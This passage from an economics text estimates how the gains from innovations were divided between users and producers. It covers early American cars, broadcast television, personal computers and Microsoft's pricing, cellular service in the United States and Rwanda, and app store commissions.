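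"Quality-Adjusted Prices for the American Automobile Industry: 1906–1940" uses prices and specifications for more than 11,000 models, taken from trade magazines for every second year. For each pair of neighboring years in the data, it runs a hedonic regression, which estimates how a product's price depends on its features. The features are the distance between the axles, engine size, and the design of mechanical parts such as the clutch, brakes and suspension. The quality-adjusted price change is the difference in price between the two years that these features do not explain. Between 1906 and 1908, for example, the price of a car with given features fell by 30 percent.

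| Year | Makers | Average price (1993 dollars) | Price of a car of 1906 quality (1993 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | about 90 | 52,640 | 52,640 |
| 1910 | 224 | 39,860 | 27,583 |
| 1914 | 140 | 44,242 | 20,424 |
| 1918 | 122 | 24,875 | 12,160 |
| 1926 | 61 | 22,082 | 10,002 |
| 1930 | 45 | 20,702 | 7,896 |
| 1940 | 21 | 16,565 | 8,107 |

Quality-adjusted car prices fell by an average of 5 percent a year, and by 1918 they had dropped by more than three-quarters. From 1906 to 1918 they fell about half as fast as personal computer prices did in the 1980s. Raff and Trajtenberg attribute roughly 60 percent of the total decline to cheaper manufacturing and 40 percent to better design. They are cautious about this split because some design changes were made to simplify production, and because prices can also fall when competition cuts profits.

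The makers in the table are firms large enough to appear in the listings for the New York Auto Show. More than a thousand firms entered the industry over time, and an early attempt to form a cartel failed. The number of makers listed then fell from 224 in 1910 to 21 in 1940. Prices fell during most of this shakeout but not during the 1930s, when the number of makers dropped from 45 to 21. Weaker competition could explain why prices stopped falling, but so could the Depression and the maturing of the technology. After the Second World War the industry settled into what Raff and Trajtenberg call a tight oligopoly. Linking their data to a later series, they found that the steep rise in car prices up to 1983 was almost entirely due to general inflation, so the few surviving firms did not take back buyers' earlier gains by raising real prices.

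These figures probably understate what mass-market buyers gained. Raff and Trajtenberg had no sales data, so they weighted every model equally, and the Ford Model T is one entry among hundreds despite its large market share. Ford launched it in 1908 at $850, introduced mass production at the end of 1913, and was selling the cheapest version for under $300 by the mid-1920s. The mass market appeared only when the price reached about $500. By 1922–24, a separate index for Ford had fallen to less than half the level of the general one. The regressions show that in some years a Ford cost 40 percent less than its size, power and equipment would predict.

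Jack Triplett, an economist, argued in a comment published with Raff and Trajtenberg's paper that the measurements listed in the magazines were poor proxies for what buyers want, such as speed, comfort and reliability. He gave the example of the British Bentley, whose engine grew from 3 to 3.5 liters between the early 1920s and the 1930s while its actual power rose from about 65–70 horsepower to 110–120. A regression on engine size would miss most of that improvement and so understate the fall in price. Triplett thought that most, but not all, such errors run in this direction.

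Raff and Trajtenberg's data contain neither costs nor profits, so they cannot show how much the makers kept. Ford's profits became public through a lawsuit. In August 1916 the company cut the price of its main model from $440 to $360, and the Dodge brothers, minority shareholders who also made a rival car, sued to make it pay out the profits as dividends instead. The court record in *Dodge v. Ford* shows that Ford had earned about $60 million in the previous year on some 470,000 cars, or about $127 a car. If it sold the same number at the lower price, the cut would transfer about $38 million a year from Ford to its buyers.

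That profit and the 40 percent discount give a rough idea of the split. Without the discount, a $440 car would have cost about $733, so a buyer who would have paid that much saved $293 while Ford earned $127, or about 30 percent of the combined gain. This share is within the range that Mansfield's studies imply for innovators and far above Nordhaus's 2 percent. Ford's true share was probably higher, because the calculation uses the discount from Ford's best years and because many buyers would not have bought a car for $733 and so gained less than $293.

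Ford's owners did extremely well. The company started in 1903 with $28,000 in cash, and in 1919 Henry Ford paid about $106 million for the 41.5 percent of the shares that other people held. Ford's lead did not last. General Motors' Chevrolet began to compete for its buyers in the mid-1920s, and Ford lost money in 1927 and 1928 while it replaced the Model T. General Motors earned $276 million in 1928. A full account of what producers gained would subtract the money that investors lost in the hundreds of carmakers that closed, which the surviving companies' accounts leave out.

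### Television: a free service paid for by advertisers

American television took its business model from radio. Stations broadcast programs to anyone with a set and an aerial, and sold advertisers access to the audience. An extra viewer cost the station nothing, and stations had no practical way to charge viewers. For viewers, this resembled the free app in the earlier example, except that they had to buy a set and sit through the commercials.

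Roger Noll, Merton Peck and John McGowan estimated the value of free broadcast television in their 1973 book *Economic Aspects of Television Regulation*. Free programs have no price, so they studied demand for cable television, which households paid for each month, often to receive broadcast channels more clearly or from farther away. Noll drew on the book in his 1974 *Comments Regarding Limitations on Programming Available Broadcast on Pay-TV Channels*, where he told the U.S. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that the free system was worth "perhaps as much as $20 billion annually" to viewers, or about 2 percent of consumer spending at the time.

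Advertisers spent between $4 billion and $5 billion a year on American television in 1973 and 1974, so viewers received $4 to $5 of value for each dollar of advertising. Most of that money went to programs, staff and agency commissions. Broadcasters' accounts, collected by the FCC, showed profits of roughly $700 million a year before tax, so broadcasters kept about 3 percent of the combined gain to viewers and themselves. Television is the only one of the three technologies with industry-wide figures for both users' and producers' gains from about the same date.

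The $20 billion estimate for viewers is much less certain than the figure for broadcasters. It measures the value of having television at all, whereas cable subscriptions show only what people paid for better reception or additional channels. Estimating the first from the second means extending the demand curve well beyond the prices cable companies charged, the same problem that makes the electricity estimate so uncertain. Besen and Mitchell (1973), in *Economic Analysis and Television Regulation*, reviewed the book for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They examined how it measured demand and concluded that the book's main policy judgments went beyond what the available research could support. Still, if the true value to viewers were only a quarter of the estimate, $5 billion, it would be about seven times the broadcasters' profits.

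Viewers' large share depended on programs staying free. Noll was addressing a proposal to let stations charge for programs. He argued that most families would be much worse off if pay television merely charged for what they already received free. Much of their surplus would go to broadcasters, and the surplus of people who stopped watching would be lost. He accepted that pay channels could benefit viewers if they added new programs. The FCC was trying to write rules that would allow new programs on pay channels but prevent charges for existing free ones.

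Regulation also helped the broadcasters. According to Besen and Mitchell, the book depicts an industry whose regulators protected broadcasters' economic position and left viewers less satisfied as a result. Stations needed a license and the government issued a limited number, so part of the $700 million came from holding a scarce license rather than from supplying a better service.

These figures exclude the makers of television sets and the advertisers. Advertisers presumably gained too, since they kept buying airtime. The figures also exclude any part of the advertising bill that shoppers paid through higher prices for advertised goods. Even if shoppers had paid the entire bill this way, about three-quarters of the $20 billion would still have been a net gain to households, although people who watched little television would have paid for programs that others enjoyed.

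## Personal computers and packaged software

Unlike broadcasters, the companies that supplied personal computers (PCs) charged every user. Most PC makers competed hard on price, but two of their suppliers had far fewer rivals. Intel made most of the processors, the chips that carry out a program's instructions, and Microsoft made the operating system, the software that other programs need to run. Users probably still received most of the gains, but the best-known estimate of those gains was revised several times.

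### How the home computer became a mass product

Engineers and hobbyists bought the first small computers in the early 1970s. The Apple II, which went on sale in June 1977, needed much less technical knowledge. It cost about $1,200 with 4 kilobytes of memory and about $2,600 with 48. According to Census Bureau surveys, 8 percent of American households had a computer in 1984, 23 percent in 1993 and 51 percent in 2000.

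IBM entered the market in 1981. To move quickly, it bought the main parts of its PC from other companies, including the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which kept the right to sell it to others. The main obstacle to copying the machine was a small built-in program that belonged to IBM. Compaq and other firms wrote their own versions of it, and after that any company could assemble a computer that ran the same software. IBM lost its dominance in the late 1980s, but Intel kept growing by selling processors to IBM's competitors (Song, 2002, *Measuring Consumer Welfare in the CPU Market*).

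Assembling PCs became a low-profit business. Makers' margins were below 5 percent, and unbranded "white box" companies built 30 percent of the PCs sold in 2002 (Goettler and Gordon, 2011, *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*). *Price Setting in an Innovative Market* (Copeland and Shapiro, 2013) argues that a PC model's price fell rapidly after launch because PC makers competed while components improved frequently, and that better components alone would not have caused the drop.

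### What the computer was worth to households

Quality-adjusted PC prices in the United States fell by about 25 percent a year from 1977 to 2004, which made a given amount of computing more than 700 times cheaper. Household spending on computers, accessories and software rose from practically nothing to 0.6 percent of total household spending. Greenwood and Kopecky used these price and spending data to estimate what the PC was worth to users.

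In their model, a household's well-being depends on its spending on other goods, c, and on the amount of computing it buys, n:

a × c^(1−σ)/(1−σ) + (1−a) × (n+k)^(1−σ)/(1−σ).

Here a is the weight on other goods, and σ measures how quickly extra amounts of a good lose their value. The small constant k is the change to the standard model that allows a price at which nobody buys. Without it, and with σ at 1 or more, losing computers altogether would make a household infinitely worse off. With k, households buy no computing once the price reaches

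((1−a)/a) × (y/k)^σ,

where y is income. The threshold is higher for richer households, so they buy first as the price falls.

Greenwood and Kopecky set k so that the model predicts no purchases in 1977, when official statistics recorded essentially none. They then chose the remaining parameters to match purchases through 2004.

The constant k has a large effect on the result. In an early version of the estimate, σ was 0.993, close enough to 1 to treat the formula as a simple logarithm. The weight on computing, 1−a, was 0.006, and k was 0.0005 in units where purchases in 2004 equal 1. Losing all computing is then equivalent to losing 0.006 × ln(1/0.0005), or about 4.6 percent of consumption. The household saves the 0.6 percent it was spending on computers, so the net loss is about 4 percent. Halving k would add 0.4 percentage points to the loss, even though k is far too small to affect the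 model's predictions for recent years.

### Four drafts, four ranges

Greenwood and Kopecky first published their estimate of the gain, about 4 percent of consumption spending, in November 2007. In April 2009 they also fitted the model to the logarithms of purchases. Logarithms measure percentage errors, so this fit gives early years as much weight as later ones. Fitting to the quantities themselves gives the most weight to recent years, when purchases were large. In March 2010 they added a version in which computing and other goods could have different values of σ. Their early 2011 drafts kept only the fits to logarithms.

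| Draft | Fitted to quantities | Fitted to logarithms | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | 3.8–3.9% | not tried | about 4% |
| April 2009 | 3.8–4.0% | 2.1–2.2% | 2 to 4% |
| March 2010, one σ | 3.8–4.0% | 2.1–2.2% | 2 to 14% |
| March 2010, two values of σ | 9.7–13.9% | 3.2–3.3% | 2 to 14% |
| Early 2011 | dropped | 2.1–3.3% | 2 to 3% |

The top of the range fell from 14 percent to 3 because Greenwood and Kopecky dropped one way of fitting the model, and the data did not change. They had a sensible reason to prefer logarithms, since purchases in the early years show what people do when prices are high. But the 4 percent and 2 percent versions both matched the historical data almost perfectly, so a close fit cannot show which is right. They also acknowledged that their method gives no margin of error and that the results depend on the formula they chose for well-being.

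The parameters in the drafts also do not reproduce the lower figure. The logarithmic version has a σ of 0.326, which implies an elasticity of about 3.07, so a 1 percent fall in price raises purchases by about 3 percent. If buyers respond that strongly at every price, consumer surplus is spending divided by the elasticity minus one, which is 0.6/(3.07 − 1), or about 0.3 percent of consumption. The constant k would lower it slightly. The drafts give 2.14 percent. The same kind of check reproduces the 4 percent in the 2009 version, so the later drafts may contain a misprint.

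Other methods give widely varying estimates. Greenwood and Kopecky estimate an elasticity of 1.83 from the yearly data, which would give a gain of 0.7 percent if it held at every price. Hausman's straight-line shortcut gives 0.16 percent. The Törnqvist price index, which Greenwood and Kopecky calculated separately, gives about 2 percent. It doesn't depend on σ or k, because it multiplies the average share of spending, 0.3 percent, by the logarithm of the price fall. About 2 percent is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but anything from below 1 percent to 4 percent is possible.

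For comparison, Greenwood and Kopecky cite studies that valued the minivan at 0.029 percent of consumption and satellite television at 0.035 percent. Even the lowest estimates for the PC are several times larger.

If the gain was 2 percent, households received more than three times what they spent on computers. As with electricity, suppliers' profits can't have exceeded what households spent, so in that case users got at least 77 percent of the combined gain. If the gain was 0.3 percent, users' minimum share falls to a third. The model can't narrow this range because it again leaves producers no profit. That fairly describes the companies that assembled PCs, but Intel charged several times what its processors cost to make.

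### Intel and AMD

Intel and its smaller rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) sold 95 percent of PC processors. Goettler and Gordon modeled their competition from 1993 to 2004, when processor performance doubled roughly every seven quarters. In the model, each firm sets its price and research spending every quarter. More research raises the chance of a better chip, and a firm that has fallen behind finds it easier to catch up. Customers who already own a processor decide whether to upgrade now or wait for a better or cheaper one. PC owners kept a processor for 3.3 years on average, and 82 percent of PC purchases in 2004 were replacements. Goettler and Gordon set seven parameters so that the model reproduced 15 features of the real market, such as average prices, market shares and the pace of improvement. They then simulated the industry without AMD, and with a planner who sets prices and research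 to maximize the total gain.

| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | $194 | $297 | $44 |
| Price as a multiple of production cost | 4.4 | 6.7 | 1 |
| Profits after research costs ($ billion) | 408 | 567 | −267 |
| Consumer surplus ($ billion) | 2,978 | 2,857 | 4,032 |
| Consumers' share of the total | 88% | 83% | over 100% |

The dollar totals cover all future years, discounted to the present. The planner sells at production cost, so it does not recover what it spends on research.

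Customers keep 83 percent of the total gains even when Intel has no competitor and charges almost seven times its production cost. One reason is that processors don't wear out, so Intel must compete with the chips already in its customers' computers. Intel also can't charge each customer a different price, and many would have paid much more than the average price.

Customers received an even larger share of the gains from further innovation. Goettler and Gordon also simulated an industry in which firms could not improve their products. Compared with that case, innovation with Intel alone in the market raised consumer surplus by 64 percent, or about $1.1 trillion, but raised Intel's profits by only 2.6 percent, or about $14 billion. Intel therefore received about 1 percent of the total gain. With both firms in the market, innovation lowered their combined profits by 13 percent, because each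 had to keep spending and cutting prices to match the other. Intel's 1 percent share is close to Nordhaus's estimate for the whole economy, although Intel was among the most profitable manufacturers of its time.

Competition from AMD was worth about $12 billion a year to customers through lower prices, but it slowed innovation slightly. A monopolist would have improved its best chip 4.2 percent faster, because it earns more from each upgrade and has to persuade owners of its old chips to buy again. Goettler and Gordon found that competition would instead speed up innovation if more customers were buying their first computer, since a monopolist could sell to them without improving its chips.

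This trade-off between prices and innovation makes Intel's conduct harder to judge. AMD accused Intel of rewarding PC makers that bought only from Intel, and in 2009 Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle. Eizenberg, Sovinsky and Pechy (2016) study how such rewards held AMD back. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations, shutting AMD out of 40 percent of the market slightly raised consumer surplus because innovation sped up, while shutting it out completely lowered consumer surplus.

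Goettler and Gordon call measuring the total value of such a product "an almost futile effort" and put more trust in the differences between scenarios. They assumed a market of 400 million customers so that the simulated firms would be worth about as much as Intel and AMD were on the stock market. The assumed market size affects the dollar totals much more than the split between consumers and producers, because a larger market raises consumer surplus and profits by nearly the same proportion.

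Song found a similar split with a different model, estimating from quarterly prices and sales between 1993 and 2000 that customers received about 90 percent of the total surplus in the late 1990s, before subtracting the firms' research spending. Goettler and Gordon's model, like many demand models, includes a random personal liking for each product. This tends to exaggerate the value of new products because every launch gives some people a new favorite. Song instead assumed that all buyers agree which processor is better but differ in how much they will pay for speed. Both studies used data from the same market research business, so they share any errors in it.

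Song also explains why Intel couldn't charge more for its fastest chips. In simulations, the price of the best processor depended mainly on its lead over the rival's best one, and much less on its own speed. When both firms improved at the same pace, prices hardly rose. Intel's 500-megahertz Pentium III sold for $696 at first and $173 a year and a half later.

These gains went to everyone who bought a computer, including businesses. They also depend on software, screens and everything else that makes a processor useful, so adding them to Greenwood and Kopecky's figure would count much of the value twice.

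### Who gained from a better chip

Each new generation of processors first benefited the customers who valued speed most. Song estimates that in early 2000, buyers of the newest chip gained more than $5,000 each on average, while buyers of the cheapest chip gained less than $100. Many buyers of the newest chip were probably businesses.

Eizenberg (2014), in *Upstream Innovation and Product Variety in the U.S. Home PC Market*, studied only households, from 2001 to 2004. In that period Intel introduced the Pentium M, a laptop processor that performed better at modest speeds. Eizenberg estimated how much households would pay for a given processor upgrade from the prices, sales and range of models on offer. The average was as much as $447, but some would have paid less than $200 and others more than $800.

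The Pentium M raised consumer surplus in the home PC market by 3 to 6 percent, according to Eizenberg's summary in Microeconomic Insights' *Forced to upgrade?*. Almost all of the gain went to the 20 percent of households willing to pay the most. When the new chip arrived, PC makers stopped selling many older models that the other 80 percent might otherwise have bought at lower prices.

Eizenberg then simulated what would have happened if makers had kept the older laptops on sale. They would have cost about $700, when most laptops cost more than $1,000, and many more price-sensitive households would have bought one. But the total gain to households and firms would not have risen, because the fixed costs of each additional model, such as marketing, would have roughly offset the benefit. Eizenberg found that these costs also took up a substantial part of what PC makers earned on each machine,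 so the difference between a laptop's price and its production cost overstates their profits.

The estimate covers only the short run. Later buyers got the Pentium M or something better at a lower price, and Eizenberg notes that the 80 percent could still gain substantially over time.

### Microsoft's price for Windows

Microsoft is the hardest case for the claim that producers keep little. In the quarter to September 2002, the division that sold Windows for PCs made an operating profit of $2.48 billion on revenue of $2.89 billion, a margin of 86 percent. The division that sold Office made $1.88 billion on $2.39 billion.

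The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. In his findings of November 1999, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson wrote that Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs had been above 90 percent every year for a decade. A network effect protected Microsoft's dominance. Developers wrote programs for Windows because most people had it, and people bought Windows because most programs ran on it. The Netscape web browser and the Java programming language threatened that dominance because they could have allowed programs to run on any operating system. Microsoft responded with restrictive contracts and other measures that kept them from spreading. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the ruling that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, but threw out Jackson's order to split the company in two. The government and Microsoft then reached a settlement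 that limited Microsoft's contracts and required it to share some technical information.

During the trial, economists disagreed about why Windows was so cheap. PC makers paid Microsoft roughly $60 a copy. Suppose the rest of a computer cost $1,900, for a total of $1,960, and a 1 percent increase in that total reduced sales by 2 percent. Charging $20 more for Windows would raise the price of the computer by about 1 percent, so Microsoft would lose about 2 percent of its sales but earn a third more on each remaining one. A company interested only in this year's profit would therefore keep raising the price of Windows, to about $520 if sales fell in a straight line as the computer's price rose, or to $1,900 if buyers were equally sensitive to price changes at every price.

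Richard Schmalensee, an MIT economist who testified for Microsoft, did this kind of calculation and got a price many times the actual one. He argued that a company with real monopoly power would have charged that price, so competition, including the threat of new competitors, must have held the actual price down.

Franklin Fisher, an MIT economist who testified for the government, replied that a monopolist may accept less profit now to earn more later. A cheap Windows brought in more users, which strengthened the network effect. Microsoft also earned money from Office on many of the same computers, and could get part of its return by restricting PC makers instead of charging them more.

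Office explains only a small part of the gap. In the example, a price of $60 would maximize this year's profit only if Microsoft earned another $920 from other products on each PC sold. Office earned about three-quarters as much profit as Windows, which suggests less than $60 a PC. Most of the gap must come from future sales, fear of new competitors, or both, which are hard to tell apart because each gives a monopolist a reason to keep its price low. Jackson thought the available data could not show whether Windows sold for less than a profit-maximizing monopolist would charge. He also held that a low price would not prove a lack of monopoly power.

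He did have evidence that Microsoft could choose its price. In a 1997 study, Microsoft considered charging $49 for the upgrade to Windows 98 but found that $89 would bring in the most revenue, so it charged $89. The appeals court added that Microsoft had set the price of Windows without considering what rivals charged, which a company in a competitive market could not do.

### What users lost

The $40 difference on an upgrade suggests roughly how much users lost through high prices. Even if competition had pushed the price of Windows to zero, the buyer of a new $1,960 computer would have saved about 3 percent. Worldwide profits from Windows, about $10 billion a year, are a rough upper limit on the total overcharge. A competitive price would also have had to cover development costs. In 2003 Microsoft agreed to pay up to $1.1 billion in vouchers to settle California customers' claims that it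 had overcharged them.

American consumer spending was about $8 trillion in 2004, so a gain of 2 to 3 percent was worth $160 billion to $240 billion a year. Windows and Office together earned about $17 billion a year, and Intel earned about $10 billion in 2004. On these figures, users kept 86 to 90 percent of the combined gain, close to the results for processors. If the PC was worth only 0.3 to 0.7 percent of consumption, their share was 47 to 67 percent. Both calculations understate the users' share, because the profits include those from business and foreign customers, whose gains are not counted.

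Users may have lost more from products that never appeared than from high prices. Jackson concluded that Microsoft's treatment of Netscape and others had discouraged investment in technologies that might have threatened Windows, which kept some useful innovations from reaching consumers. The calculations above leave out this loss because sales data can't be used to estimate the value of products that were never sold.

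Microsoft also expanded into servers, the computers that store files and run shared services for an office. Its share of server operating systems rose from about 20 percent to nearly 60 percent. In 2004 the European Commission fined it €497 million, partly for withholding information that rivals needed to make their servers work well with Windows PCs.

Economists of the "Chicago school" had long doubted that a monopolist gains from making rivals' products work less well with its own. If customers buy two products in fixed proportions, a company with a monopoly in one can collect the whole monopoly profit through its price, and good rival versions of the other make the combination more valuable. *Leveraging Monopoly Power by Limiting Interoperability*, by Christos Genakos and co-authors, argues that this reasoning fails when customers differ. Microsoft could not easily charge large businesses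 more than other customers for the same PC software. Businesses that needed servers valued the whole system more, so Microsoft could charge them extra by selling them the servers too. Genakos and his co-authors estimated from PC and server sales data that Microsoft had an incentive to make rivals' servers work less well, particularly around 2000. The direct losses fell on businesses, which may have passed some of them on to their own customers.

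### The businesses that bought computers

Businesses bought computers before most households did. Bresnahan estimated the gain from falling mainframe prices in financial services between 1958 and 1972. A bank's output is hard to measure, so he inferred what better service was worth to customers from the firms' demand for computers. He reasoned that a firm in a competitive industry buys on behalf of its customers, because it can recover the cost of a computer only if they value the improved service. He estimated that the gain was several times what these firms spent on the machines.

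In 1996, Hitt and Brynjolfsson tested whether firms keep the gains from computers as profit, using data on information technology spending by 370 large American firms. They compared each firm's computer spending with its output and profits, and estimated the benefit to consumers from the demand for computers. Computers raised output by more than they cost and produced substantial value for consumers, but firms that spent more on them did not earn higher profits. Competitors could buy the same machines, so the firms that invested had to pass the savings on to customers. The estimate of consumers' gains still relies on Bresnahan's reasoning that firms buy on their customers' behalf, but the lack of higher profits makes it more believable.

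## Mobile phones, smartphones and app stores

Mobile phone companies, like television stations, needed government licenses, and early customers could usually choose between only two of them. Phone users paid by the month and by the minute, which television viewers did not, so their bills show what calling was worth to them. Smartphones later added another powerful seller, the company that controls the phone's software and takes a cut of what users buy through it.

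### Cellular service in the United States

Cellular service began in Chicago in late 1983. By the end of 1996 Americans had about 42 million cell phones, and the average subscriber spent $48.84 a month. In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, Hausman (1997) estimated what the service was worth to subscribers. The lowest figures for electricity and the PC came from his straight-line shortcut.

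Hausman's data came from a confidential survey of operators in the 30 largest metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993. The cheapest plan for 160 minutes a month cost $55 in Buffalo and $125 in New York. He compared subscriber numbers across cities and years, adjusting for income, population and commuting time. Because operators may charge more where demand is strong, he used only the part of each city's price that he could predict from outside factors, such as prices in the other cities and construction costs. He estimated that a 10 percent higher price reduced subscriptions by about 5 percent.

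Because demand responded so weakly to price, Hausman had to choose the price at which demand stops. A straight demand line gave a gain of $24.2 billion a year, which he treated as a lower bound. A curved line, which he cut off using 1985 as the starting point, gave $49.8 billion, equal to a year's spending of $24.6 billion divided by one minus the elasticity. That estimate counts gains up to a price of about $200 a month, and stopping at $150 would lower it to about $37 billion. The standard errors are also large, at $8.1 billion for the straight line and $22.6 billion for the curve.

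Hausman thought that even the straight-line demand curve gave too low an estimate. He took it to mean that nobody would pay more than $97 a month, and because some customers were already paying $125, he raised the lower bound to $31 billion. This looks like a mistake. On the straight line, $97 is the most any subscriber would pay on top of the existing price, so the highest price anyone would pay is about $146 and the lower bound should stay at $24 billion.

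Subscribers therefore gained between $1 and $2 for each dollar they spent. Even if all that spending had been profit for operators, subscribers would have kept half to two-thirds of the combined gain. Their actual share was higher, because operators had to pay to build and run networks. Hausman and the economist Gregory Rosston estimated that users' yearly surplus from the licenses of the 1980s was at least ten times what producers gained.

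Ariel Pakes, an economist who commented on the paper, pointed out that the demand figures include businesses as well as households, and that businesses probably made up a large part of the market and cared less about price. Only about 16 percent of Americans used a cell phone in 1996. Pakes distrusted the statistical model but accepted the lower bound, because he found it hard to imagine that the businessperson who most valued a cell phone would value it at less than $100 a month.

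### What the delay cost, and what the price index missed

Cellular technology, which AT&T invented, was ready in the early 1970s. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) spent years deciding whether to give AT&T the only license, keep it out, or let companies compete, and finally allowed two operators in each city. Scandinavia and Japan had cellular service before the United States did.

Hausman estimated what Americans lost in 1983 because cellular service had not started ten years earlier. Assuming a price 50 percent above the 1994 level, he calculated a loss of $33.5 billion for that year, or $16.7 billion if demand had also been only half as strong. He put the total loss from the delay at close to $100 billion.

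Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, replied that an earlier service would have been much more expensive. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. An earlier FCC decision would also have licensed only one operator per city, so customers in the 1970s would have faced a monopoly. Rosston had a reason to defend the FCC, but the handset prices are a strong objection. Few households would have bought a $2,600 phone, so most of the early loss from the delay would have fallen on businesses and the rich.

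The official telephone price index missed this gain because the Bureau of Labor Statistics left out cellular service until the late 1990s. The index, which covered local and long-distance calls, rose by 1.02 percent a year between 1988 and 1996. Adding cellular service late would not have fixed this, since a price index misses the gain from a product's first appearance. Hausman instead treated a product that did not yet exist as one priced just high enough that nobody bought it, so its arrival counts as a large price cut. With cellular service and voicemail added this way, the index falls by 1.35 percent a year.

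His *Cellular Telephone, New Products and the CPI* (1999) puts the error lower, at 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points a year. Pakes thought the right correction for consumers might be smaller still, since a consumer index should exclude business demand. Telephone service made up 1.7 percent of the consumer price index, so an error of 2 points would have changed overall inflation by only about 0.03 points a year.

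### Rwanda, 2005 to 2008

Rwanda is a better test of what ordinary people gain, because its phone users were poor and nearly complete records of their calls exist. Average consumption was $265 per person in 2005. The cheapest mainstream handset cost about $70 that year, or three and a half months of average consumption, and about $20 by 2009, according to a 2013 draft of Björkegren's *The Adoption of Network Goods*. The main operator had more than 88 percent of the market, and its subscriptions grew from about 300,000 in January 2005 to 1.5 million in May 2009.

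The published version, *The Adoption of Network Goods* (Björkegren 2019), uses the operator's records to value the network one connection at a time. A phone is worth more when more of its owner's friends and relatives have one. This network effect is hard to measure, because two friends may buy phones in the same month only because both got a raise. Björkegren avoided the problem by looking at how people used their phones after buying them. Subscribers paid for calls by the second, so someone who called a sister for a minute must have valued that minute at its price or more. Over the period, the operator cut its real prices by 76 percent and extended coverage from 60 to 95 percent of the country's land. How people's calls to each contact changed as prices fell and coverage grew shows how much they would have paid for those calls.

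The model then lets each person choose when to buy a phone by weighing the growing value of calling people who already have one against the falling price of a handset. Because each purchase makes others more worthwhile, the same prices can lead to slow or fast adoption. Björkegren calculates both, so his results are ranges.

A follow-up paper, *Competition in Network Industries* (Björkegren, 2020), divides the gains from 2005 to 2008 and simulates what would have happened if the government had licensed a capable rival in January 2005. The rival that did enter that year was badly run. A newspaper reported that it had no customer-service department and employed 12 people only to play on the company soccer team.

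| Gain, 2005–2008 ($ million) | As it happened | With a capable rival |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 168–194 | 281–365 |
| Operators | 108–126 | 103–105 |
| Government | 58–66 | 62–68 |
| Users' share of the total | 50% | 63–68% |

Users got half of the gain, the operator a third, and the government the remaining sixth. If subscriptions averaged about 800,000 over the four years, each user gained $50 to $60 a year after paying for calls and the handset. That is about a fifth of average consumption in Rwanda, though phone owners were richer than most Rwandans. The estimate is too low because it counts only voice calls and leaves out text messages. The operator's figure overstates its profit because it doesn't subtract fixed costs and license fees.

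With a capable rival, prices would have fallen by another 30 to 50 percent, and users' gains would have risen by much more than the operators' profits fell. These results depend on the fee that one operator pays when its customers call the other's. At 11 cents a minute, competition has the effects shown in the table. If the two companies had set the fee themselves, they would have chosen 33 to 43 cents, keeping prices at 80 to 90 percent of their actual level. A network effect therefore need not give one company control of the market if a regulator makes the networks connect on reasonable terms.

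The government's taxes on handsets and calls kept some people from getting a phone, which also made phones less valuable to everyone who would have called those people. Björkegren's 2019 paper finds that the loss to society was as much as 3.12 times the revenue the taxes raised.

The same spillover appeared in a 2008 program that gave 53,352 cheap handsets to poor rural districts. Some recipients apparently resold theirs, and many of the phones ended up in cities, but their eventual users used them about as much as people who had paid full price. Björkegren and Karaca (2020), in *The Effect of Network Adoption Subsidies*, estimate that 73 to 76 percent of the extra revenue the program brought the operator came from people who had not received a subsidized phone.

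### Better smartphones at the same price

Average phone prices in the United States were roughly flat between 2010 and 2018, but Aizcorbe, Byrne and Sichel estimated in *Getting Smart About Phones* that quality-adjusted prices fell by 17 percent a year. At that rate, a phone that cost $600 in 2018 would have cost more than $2,600 at 2010 prices. Most buyers gained less than the $2,000 difference, because few would have paid $2,600 for a phone, but everyone who replaced an old phone benefited from the improvement.

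Competition also affects which phones exist. A maker that adds a model takes some sales from its rivals, which is profitable for the maker but worth nothing to society, and this can lead to too many models. But the maker cannot capture the model's full value to the people who prefer it, which can lead to too few. Fan and Yang (2020), in *Competition, Product Proliferation, and Welfare*, modelled the American market using data from January 2009 to March 2013 and found that it had too few products. They also found that weaker competition would reduce both the number and the variety of phones, so a merger could hurt buyers by removing models as well as by raising prices. A study that held the range of phones fixed would miss the harm from removing models.

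That differs from Eizenberg's result for home PCs, where keeping older laptops on sale would have helped price-sensitive households but not raised the total gain. The two studies cover slightly different questions, one about new models and the other about discontinued ones. In both markets, sellers chose which products to sell with their own profits in mind, and buyers with unusual tastes or small budgets were the most likely to go without.

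### Apps and the store's commission

Ghose and Han (2014), in *Estimating Demand for Mobile Applications in the New Economy*, estimated demand for apps on Apple's and Google's platforms and put users' gain in the United States at about $33.6 billion a year, or a little over $100 a person. They cite an estimate of just over $50 billion for the worldwide app market in 2013. Unless the United States made up over two-thirds of that market, American users gained more than they and advertisers spent. The $33.6 billion figure may be too high, because demand models can exaggerate the value of new products, as with processors, and app stores have many new products. Ghose and Han also found that putting ads in an app reduced demand as much as an 8 percent price increase, while letting users buy extras inside it raised demand as much as a 28 percent discount.

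Apple opened its App Store in 2008 and took 30 percent of what users paid for apps. It later applied the same rate to digital purchases inside apps, and Google's store adopted similar terms. Since 2021 Apple has charged 15 percent to developers with sales under $1 million a year.

How much of the commission users pay depends on how much each additional user costs the developer. If an additional user costs nothing, the developer keeps 70 percent of its revenue at any price, so the commission doesn't change the most profitable price and comes entirely out of the developer's profit. If each additional user costs money, as when a music service pays record labels, the commission raises the most profitable price. The table shows this for the app market from the first section, where demand is p = 100 − q.

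| Cost per user | Commission | Price | Users gain | Developer gains | Store gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | none | $50.00 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 0 |
| $0 | 30% | $50.00 | 1,250 | 1,750 | 750 |
| $40 | none | $70.00 | 450 | 900 | 0 |
| $40 | 15% | $73.53 | 350 | 596 | 292 |
| $40 | 30% | $78.57 | 230 | 321 | 505 |

In the last row, users lose almost half their surplus. In the costless case they lose nothing at first, but a developer that expects to earn 30 percent less may never build the app.

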